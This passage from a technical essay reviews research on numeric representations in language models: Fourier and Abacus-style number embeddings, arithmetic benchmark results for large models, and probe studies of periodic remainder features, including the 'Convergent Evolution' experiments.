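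The three models whose digits were replaced had almost identical scores, although their baselines ranged from 30% to 95%. The new encoder and decoder therefore probably account for most of the performance, and pretraining for little of it. The models' collapse on longer numbers may be partly due to training on 6-digit numbers, which gives them no practice with input digits in higher columns. Abacus embeddings avoid this problem by starting their position numbering at a random value during training.

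The other design has a different weakness on long numbers. With the default periods, its circles cover only the last 12 digits before the decimal point, but these models were adding numbers of 15 to 30 digits or more. For the higher digits, the models had only the text and the number's rough size. Unless the experiments used different periods, they did not fully test Fourier codes on long numbers.

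The closest comparison is with the team's test of Abacus-style positions on Qwen3-0.6B, described earlier. The added encoder did better than Abacus at trained lengths and about equally well with one or two extra digits, but with three or four it scored far below Abacus's 34.20%. Position labels therefore helped more with generalizing to longer numbers, as one would expect if alignment is the main difficulty. But Barman and colleagues trained the encoder with extra losses and report no run that used those losses without it, so some of its gains may come from the losses.

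The same uncertainty affects the probe results. Barman and colleagues tested whether a linear probe could read the last digit of the sum from Llama-3.2-1B just before the model began its answer. The probe was right 12.7% of the time after plain training, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and 84.8% of the time with the encoder and extra losses. They conclude that better access to numerical information isn't enough for a model to extend addition to longer numbers.

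That is plausible, but the probes used only numbers up to 999, so they don't show that the information was still readable at the lengths where the model failed. The plain model also got 94.44% of sums right at trained lengths, so it evidently didn't need the last digit in this form before starting a long answer, where the last digit comes at the end when writing from left to right.

These sums were all additions. The team also retrained all the weights of each model and did not report how well the model handled language afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that a number encoder can improve a pretrained model's addition, but not that a general-purpose model can gain this ability without losing others.

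### Mixed results from other retrofits

Tests on tasks other than arithmetic have had mixed results. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (Xu, Peshin and colleagues, 2026) adapted Qwen3-0.6B to recommend products on three sets of Amazon reviews. The model turned a user's history and each product's description into vectors, and recommended the products whose vectors best matched the user's. The text already included prices, but the researchers also encoded them with Fourier features and inserted the result as extra tokens.

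Inserting the price tokens directly raised the share of users whose next item was among the top five recommendations from 4.15% to 4.63% for beauty products and from 2.05% to 2.42% for sports goods, but lowered it from 6.00% to 5.57% for toys. The price tokens helped with toys only when a small transformer first combined them with tokens a larger language model produced from the text. This gave a share of 6.95%, compared with 6.37% for the larger model's tokens alone. The encoded prices contain useful information, but inserting them directly doesn't reliably help.

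A less invasive option is to correct the number vectors a model already has. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that these vectors already encode numbers accurately, which left few errors to correct. Correcting them improved arithmetic, but the paper calls the experiment "anecdotal" in scale. If a model's vectors for short numbers are already this good, an engineered code has little room to improve them. This fits the results of *Neural Isomorphic Fields*, whose frozen operations helped a language model with numbers of 14 to 20 digits but made almost no difference on ordinary school problems.

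### What large models can calculate without them

Kreitner and colleagues tested eight large models from 2025 on the same kinds of problem they had used for their small models, with 500 problems per task and numbers of up to 15 significant digits. They told the models not to use calculators or other tools, but couldn't check whether the closed models used them anyway. The table gives exact-match accuracy and the average number of tokens generated. Each model used its highest reasoning setting, except Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick, which answered without extended reasoning.

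| Model | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Division | Tokens per multiplication | Tokens per division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 91.4% | 8,749 | 16,165 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 89.4% | 87.2% | 45.4% | 1,820 | 3,133 |
| Qwen3 235B | 92.0% | 64.2% | 47.0% | 5,789 | 8,161 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 92.4% | 63.6% | 54.0% | 6,921 | 9,079 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0% | 42.2% | 48.0% | 11,901 | 11,462 |
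| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.0% | 27.8% | 31.6% | 13,698 | 15,390 |
| Kimi K2 | 70.2% | 23.2% | 21.0% | 78 | 13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.0% | 15.6% | 13.6% | 11 | 12 |

Kreitner and colleagues base their description of addition as almost perfectly solved on the share of leading digits that were right. Exact-match scores on addition and subtraction ranged from 50.0% to 98.4%. Even GPT-5 used an average of 3,779 tokens per problem.

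Multiplication and division depend much more on reasoning. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 used about 20 tokens and got 14.2% of multiplications and 6.6% of divisions right. With full reasoning, it got 97.8% of multiplications right, the same score as the small BitTokens model, which was trained for these tasks and uses about two output tokens.

The team says that a single hard calculation takes between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens. GPT OSS 120B is an exception, scoring 87.2% on multiplication with an average of 1,820 tokens. Multiplying two 9-digit numbers, about the average length in this test, requires 81 digit products, so that is still more than 20 tokens per product. Gemini 2.5 Flash used over seven times as many tokens as GPT OSS 120B and scored 27.8%, so much of the token use seems to come from how a model reasons rather than from the calculation itself.

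All eight models read numbers as ordinary subword, three-digit or single-digit tokens. Kreitner and colleagues name no released general-purpose model that uses number embeddings.

Ni's tests also show that reasoning helps most with longer numbers. With minimal reasoning, Gemini 3 scored 92.5% on number tasks at ordinary lengths and 63.4% on longer ones. Extended reasoning raised the score on longer numbers to 85.0% but lowered the score at ordinary lengths to 86.4%. Reasoning can therefore introduce errors on problems that a model could already solve.

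Ni also found that accuracy on isolated number tasks doesn't predict how well a model uses numbers in text. Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning outscored GPT-5.4 on isolated tasks, but it solved 26.4% of school word problems with altered numbers, while GPT-5.4 solved 96.8%. An embedding that improves only calculation could leave such problems unsolved.

Small models without reasoning still struggle with much shorter numbers. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five open models with roughly 0.8 to 3 billion parameters 16,991 multiplications, none larger than a 3-digit number times a 4-digit one. The models had to answer without tools or written steps. Their accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

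The larger Qwen model, Qwen3.5-2B, scored 56.4%, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit, which would fit a separate Fourier feature with period 2. But they examined only the model's answers, not its internals, and the Llama and Gemma models showed no such pattern.

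### Reasoning chains and calculators

A model with ordinary tokens can do long arithmetic by reasoning or by using a calculator, so a number embedding must offer some benefit even when these methods are available. Reasoning requires no change to the model's input or output, and GPT-5's results show how accurate it can be. Its main drawback is the computation it requires, which grows quickly when a task needs many calculations.

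Written steps don't always show how a model reached its answer, either. Barman and colleagues switched off Qwen3-32B's built-in reasoning mode, gave it a complete rule for column addition and asked it to write down every step. At 35 digits, the model got 39% of sums right, compared with 26% when it answered directly and 14% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. But the carries in its written steps were right only about half the time, no better than always writing the same carry. Of its 594 correct sums across all lengths, only 28 matched the result of its own steps, so the model evidently reached most of its correct answers in some other way. Models trained to reason may follow their steps more closely.

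A calculator gives exact answers for numbers of any length, as long as the model sends it the right calculation. For a chatbot that has to multiply two long numbers, a calculator is better than any embedding described so far. Kreitner and colleagues object that the model has to recognize every calculation, write it out and wait for the result, and that it can't use intermediate results while processing a token. These drawbacks matter more for a table with thousands of numbers than for one multiplication. Ordinary tokenization also uses many tokens for such a table, so encoding each number as a single token would shorten the input even if a calculator did all the arithmetic.

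Text-embedding models, which search engines use to match queries with documents, turn a whole passage into one vector and can't write out steps or call a tool. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 of them on numerical details in text, and their average accuracy was 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The paper recommends designing these models to treat numbers differently from words. For search, a number code would need to preserve size and order more than exact digits, which is a different goal from that of FoNE and BitTokens.

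## When models learn periodic number features without help

A pretrained language model forms its own number circles from text, instead of being given them as in FoNE. In 2024, Zhou, Fu and colleagues found peaks in GPT-2's number embeddings. They now consider such peaks weak evidence that a model has learned anything about remainders. *Convergent Evolution*, which Deqing Fu published in April 2026 with four colleagues, including the other three researchers from the 2024 study, tests whether the peaks show, as they had seemed to, that predicting the next word teaches a model something about arithmetic.

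### Peaks without a model

Fu and colleagues computed the same kind of spectrum for many more systems, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer language models such as Mamba, and two older methods, GloVe and FastText, that give each word a single fixed vector. Every system had Fourier spikes (peaks higher than the neighbouring frequencies) at periods 2, 5 and 10.

They then took the spectrum of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a large collection of web text, without using a model. The same spikes appeared, probably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than 47 or 103. An embedding that encoded only how common a number is would therefore have the spikes too. Zhou and colleagues had already complained in the FoNE paper that number embeddings mainly reflect how often numbers appear in text.

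How often a number appears in text is of little use for arithmetic. It may distinguish 50 from 47, but it gives a model no reason to group 47 with 107 rather than with 43.

### Remainders that a probe can read

A stricter test uses a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict, from a number's embedding, its remainder when divided by the period. If the probe succeeds on numbers it was not trained on, the residue classes are separable in the embeddings. For period 10, this means that flat boundaries can separate the embeddings of numbers ending in 7 from those of numbers with other endings. Fu and colleagues call this separability "geometric convergence" and the appearance of spikes "spectral convergence".

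Testing each probe on 100 new numbers matters because memorizing the 900 it trained on wouldn't help there. Each embedding has 1,024 dimensions, and with more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes random labels as a standard check on whether a probe has only memorized its examples.

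Fu and colleagues score the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing. For T equally common remainders,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

The κ values are multiplied by 100, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 100. For the last digit, a κ of 85.4 corresponds to 86.9% accuracy, and a κ of 28.8 corresponds to 35.9% accuracy.

They first compared a transformer and an LSTM trained on the same text. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and updates a memory. The transformer scored 96 for parity and 85 for the last digit. The LSTM stayed near 0 for every remainder, although its embeddings had more power than the transformer's at period 10 and that period's harmonics. The raw frequency counts also scored at chance.

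### Why a spike isn't enough

Fu and colleagues prove that spikes and separable classes can come apart completely. Write a number as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T below it. For 47 and T = 10, r is 7 and m is 4. Then place every number on a line at

e(n) = Ar + Bm

where A sets the distance between neighbouring last digits and B the distance between blocks.

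The power at period 10 and its harmonics depends only on the average position of the numbers with each last digit. Each last digit occurs once per block, so the Bm term adds the same amount to all ten averages. The averages for 7 and 8 therefore differ by A regardless of B, and the power depends only on A.

Suppose A = 1 and B = 0.001. Then the numbers from 0 to 999 that end in 7 map to values between 7 and 7.099, and a probe can read the last digit without error. If B is 1 instead, 47 maps to 11, as do 29, 38, 56 and 65. The power at period 10 hasn't changed and is still about a hundred times that of the neighbouring frequencies, but the best possible linear classifier would now get only 10.9% of the last digits right, and its accuracy approaches 10% as the range of numbers grows.

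The proof uses a larger B, more than nine times A. At A = 1 and B = 10, every number sits at its own value, and period 10 no longer stands out from neighbouring periods. The theorem is therefore about the amount of power at a period rather than the height of a visible peak, but the example with A = B shows that a tall peak isn't enough either.

For the remainder classes to overlap in a model with many dimensions, the other differences between numbers must also lie in the same directions as the differences in remainder. The project page for *Convergent Evolution* describes A and B as vectors on independent axes, but if they were independent, a probe could ignore the B axis and read the remainder perfectly.

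Fu and colleagues measured this as the ratio of the spread between class averages to the spread inside the classes, in the direction where that ratio is highest. The LSTM's ratio was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's. Inside the LSTM's classes, the variance was also 8,569 times as large in the widest direction as in the narrowest. Under Fu and colleagues' bounds, this unevenness leaves the ratio for the last digit uncertain by a factor of up to 9 × 8,569, or about 77,000, which is why the spectrum is such a poor guide to that ratio.

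The theorem's converse states that no linear probe can beat guessing when there is no power at period T and its harmonics. This is not true of every linear classifier. If three even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers lie at 0, both groups average 0, so period 2 has no power, but the rule "anything below −0.5 is even" gets five of the six right. The converse does hold for logistic regression, the probe Fu and colleagues used, because its best fit gives every class the same probability when the classes are equally large and have the same average.

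### What the text contributes

To find out where separable classes come from, Fu and colleagues trained transformers of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They kept the network the same and removed different kinds of information, either from the text itself or from what the model could access in it. The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained in every version.

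| Version | What the model can still learn from | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal text | Everything | 85.4 |
| Up to 8 numbers in view | Words and a few other numbers | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | Nearby text | 72.0 |
| Up to 2 numbers in view | Words and one other number | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | A short phrase | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | A few tokens | 47.3 |
| One number in view | Words only | 45.0 |
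| Windows of 2 tokens | One neighbouring token | 40.3 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | The order of numbers, but not the words around them | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled at random | The frequency of each number | Chance |

The swapped version replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other texts, kept in their original order. The model could learn from sequences such as 15, 20, 25, but not from phrases such as "about 50 people". When the model could see only one number at a time, it could learn from the phrases but not the sequences. Each source of information produced some separable structure, but the model needed both to get close to its normal score.

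A model that sees only four tokens at a time learns less about language in general, which may explain some of the decline in its number embeddings with short windows. The swapped and resampled versions are cleaner tests because they don't change the words or the context length.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) offers a theory of how such patterns in text turn into waves. If how often two items occur together depends only on the distance between them on a cycle, as it roughly does for months, then the main directions in the embeddings are sine and cosine waves around the cycle. For numbers on a line, the same reasoning most naturally gives slow waves that encode size. A wave with period 10 would also need numbers with the same last digit to appear in similar contexts, which is the kind of information the swapping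 and resampling removed.

### Architecture and optimizer

The network and its training method also affected the result. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are linear recurrent networks. Like an LSTM, they update a memory as they read each token, but they use a simpler rule. AdamW and Muon are optimizers, algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. The table gives κ for the last digit.

| Network | Muon | AdamW |
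|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | Near 0 |

The two linear networks did almost as well as the transformer, so reading one token at a time is not the obstacle. PPMI and word2vec, classical methods that build word vectors from neighbouring words, scored 27.1 and 29.3 on the same text, lower than the transformer scored when it could see only one number.

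Neither optimizer was better for every network. In the Muon runs, AdamW still updated the embedding table at the same learning rate as in the other runs, so the 13-point gap for the transformer must come from how the layers above the embeddings developed.

The LSTM's failure probably has more to do with how hard its 12-layer stack is to train than with LSTMs in general. Fu and colleagues first attributed it to the architecture because a 4-layer version also failed. But adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised κ to 85 for parity and 39 for the last digit, and reduced the unevenness inside the classes from 8,569 to 1,048. The original LSTM also lacked normalization and had only about half as many parameters outside its embeddings as the other networks.

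### Remainders that have little to do with ten

The transformer trained on normal text scored 96.1 on remainders modulo 2, 85.4 modulo 10, 63.5 modulo 5 and 34.9 modulo 4. It scored near chance modulo 3, 7 and 9.

It is odd that 5 scored lower than 10, since the last digit determines the remainder after division by 5. The restriction to linear probes could explain this. On a circle with period 10, 2 and 7 are opposite each other, so no flat boundary can separate them from the other eight digits. A low κ can therefore mean that the information is present but takes more than one linear step to extract.

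Fu and colleagues attribute the preference for periods 2, 5 and 10 to the tokenizer, but their own tests of released models cast doubt on this. The table shows κ for some of these models. The negative values are slightly worse than guessing.

| Model | mod 2 | mod 3 | mod 5 | mod 7 | mod 9 | mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
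| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | 99.7 | −7.1 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0 | 73.7 | 99.9 | −10.1 | −1.1 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

All three Llama models have one token for each number up to 999, but their scores for separating remainders after division by 3 range from 34.3 to 99.8. DeepSeek-V3 even separates remainders after division by 7, a number that has no connection with decimal digits. The tokenizer may determine which remainders a model learns first, but with enough parameters or training text, models learn others too.

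Fu and colleagues also tested numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens, by probing the last token's vector halfway through the network. Llama-3-8B scored 98.5 for the last two digits and 92.1 for the last three. They describe this test as harder because the last token alone doesn't identify the number, but it may not be much harder for Llama. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so the last token of a six-digit number contains exactly the last three digits, and 90% of the numbers below a million have six digits. If the test numbers were sampled evenly, a probe that only recognized the last token would score about 90. GPT-2's tokenizer has no such rule, so its score of 98.1 for the last three digits is better evidence that a model combines information from several tokens.

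### Training on addition alone

Separable classes can also arise without training on text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers of the same size from random weights on 3 billion tokens of addition problems. In one version, the inputs had 1 to 9 digits, and the tokenizer split them into groups of up to three digits. In the other, both inputs and their sum were at most 999, so each was a single token.

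The 9-digit models developed clear spikes and almost perfect κ for 2, 5 and 10 with either optimizer, but the 3-digit models did not. Muon produced spikes at periods unrelated to ten, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, one of two runs memorized the training problems and only much later began to solve new ones, a delayed jump known as grokking. The other run never learned to solve new problems. Another probe, which reads the last digit from an embedding's angle on a circle, was right 84% of the time for a 9-digit model and 11% for a 3-digit one.

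This happens because splitting a number into several tokens creates remainder problems. In 653,821 + 249,400 = 903,221, the last tokens add up to 1,221, but the model has to write 221, the remainder after division by 1,000. It then adds the carried 1 to 653 and 249 to get 903. With single-token sums up to 999, the model never has to take a remainder. Nothing in the training data refers to base ten either, since the token for 653 is just one of a thousand symbols and doesn't show the digits 6, 5 and 3.

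The AdamW run that solved new problems therefore learned to add without separable last digits. GPT-2-XL did much the same in the 2024 study when it was trained from random weights.

Fu and colleagues give a more formal version of the argument, but it has a gap. They reason that a model has to tell all 1,000 possible output tokens apart, that this requires power at period 1,000 and its harmonics, and that this implies power at every period that divides 1,000. But with 1,000 numbers, those harmonics include every frequency in the spectrum, so any set of distinct embeddings, including those of the single-token models, has power at some of them, though not necessarily at period 10.

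Uneven grouping might push the model to learn the digits inside a token. If the experiment used Llama's usual left-to-right grouping, 1,653 would be split into 165 and 3. To add it to 789, the model would have to separate 165 into 1 and 65, which requires knowing its digits. The mod-1,000 account assumes that the groups line up from the units, so it doesn't cover such sums.

The two versions also differed in the amount of data, because there are only about 500,000 3-digit sums, and the models went through them roughly 1,000 times. Fu and colleagues therefore trained models on 6-digit addition with two tokenizers. The periodic structure appeared again when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when it gave most numbers their own token. This is good evidence that the tokenizer matters, although the second model also had to learn vectors for up to a million numbers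 instead of a thousand.

The same explanation fits other small models. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a transformer learned to multiply 4-digit numbers written one digit per token, and the embeddings of the ten digits formed a circle in order from 0 to 9. Each digit of such a model's answer is a remainder after division by 10. *Context Staircase* (2026) found a weaker pattern in embeddings trained on addition. These embeddings separated odd from even numbers only late in training.

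### Addition in base 15 and base 16

If models learn periodic features to compute remainders, changing the number base should change the periods. Fu and colleagues trained models on sums of up to 6 digits in bases 10, 15 and 16. Probes recovered remainders perfectly modulo 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and modulo 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the probes did no better than guessing, and the spikes in the Fourier spectrum appeared at random frequencies.

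The base-15 result is strong evidence that the number system used in training determines the periods. If transformers tended to learn periods of 2 or 10 whatever the base, those periods would have appeared there too.

Base 16 is harder to explain, since the last digit shows whether a number is even, just as it does in base 10. Fu and colleagues point to the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a remainder problem into smaller, independent ones when the divisor's factors share no divisor other than 1. The remainder after division by 10, for example, is equivalent to the pair of remainders after division by 2 and by 5, so 7 corresponds to (1, 2). Fifteen splits into 3 and 5 in the same way. Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 and can't be split like this, which they suggest leaves the model with too little incentive to learn parity.

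*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) offers some support from a different task, multiplication. It found that where the task's algebra splits into smaller cyclic parts, the Fourier features that transformers learn split in the same way.

The 9-digit models are a problem for this explanation. Their tokens run up to 999, and 1,000 splits into 8 and 125, neither of which splits any further. These models should therefore have gained little from learning parity, but probes for it were almost perfect. Three bases are also too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause. Base 9, which can't be split, and base 14, which can, would be useful further tests.

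### What FoNE supplies

FoNE uses one token for each whole number. Training on addition with this kind of tokenization did not reliably produce periodic structure. The two results are compatible because FoNE's formula fixes the period-10 circle, which makes the ten classes separable before training starts.

FoNE also restores the pressure to compute remainders, which is lost when each number is an ordinary single token. Its number head predicts each digit separately, and each digit of a sum is a remainder after division by 10. A model with ordinary single-token numbers picks the entire number at once, so it never has to produce individual digits.

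Hand-built circles lack some of the structure that models learn from text. Odd and even digits alternate around a period-10 circle, so a straight line through it can classify at most six of the ten correctly by parity. A linear probe for parity would therefore do badly on that circle, while it scores 99.4 on GPT-2's own embeddings. FoNE adds accurately without a period-2 circle, so exact addition evidently doesn't require linearly separable parity in the input, and later layers can compute parity if it is needed.

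### Whether separable classes make addition easier

In an appendix, Fu and colleagues train two of their language models further on addition. The model with separable residue classes, which had been trained on normal text, learned faster than the model without them, which had been trained on randomly resampled numbers. Both had Fourier spikes, so the spikes can't explain the difference.

This connects separable classes with learning, but doesn't show that they caused it. Training only on random numbers also gives a model no information about their size or order, and nothing that would lead its layers to develop ways of using them. Testing the versions with short windows or few numbers in view, which had intermediate κ from 40.3 to 77.2, would have shown whether learning speeds up as κ rises. Moving only the embeddings into an untrained model, as Zhou, Fu and colleagues did in 2024, would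 also have removed the influence of the other layers.

Independent studies find a similar connection in large models. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, report that different model families develop equivalent wave patterns, making their number representations largely interchangeable. Strengthening the pattern could reduce arithmetic errors, which is better evidence of a causal role than a probe alone. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* found that deviations from the pattern explain some of a model's arithmetic mistakes, but that OLMo 2 32B doesn't follow it.

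The structure can also appear during a calculation. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) examined a language model doing addition and subtraction and found that its vectors at layer 34 showed little grouping by the last digit of the result. At layer 35, the vectors began to form a circle, and a linear probe for the result became much more accurate. A probe trained on one operation worked well on the other, although the planes containing the two operations' circles were only weakly aligned.

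Even when the inputs' remainders can be read from a model's hidden states, the result's remainder may not be. Barman and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.2-1B after ordinary training on addition. A probe of its hidden states still read the last digits of the two inputs correctly 87.0% and 98.1% of the time, but it identified the sum's remainder after division by 5 only 25.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

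No independent replication of the controlled experiments seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, prompted by an online discussion of the paper, discusses the results without testing them, placing them in a wider debate about whether different networks converge on the same representations. It suggests that most disagreements in that debate are about what counts as "the same".
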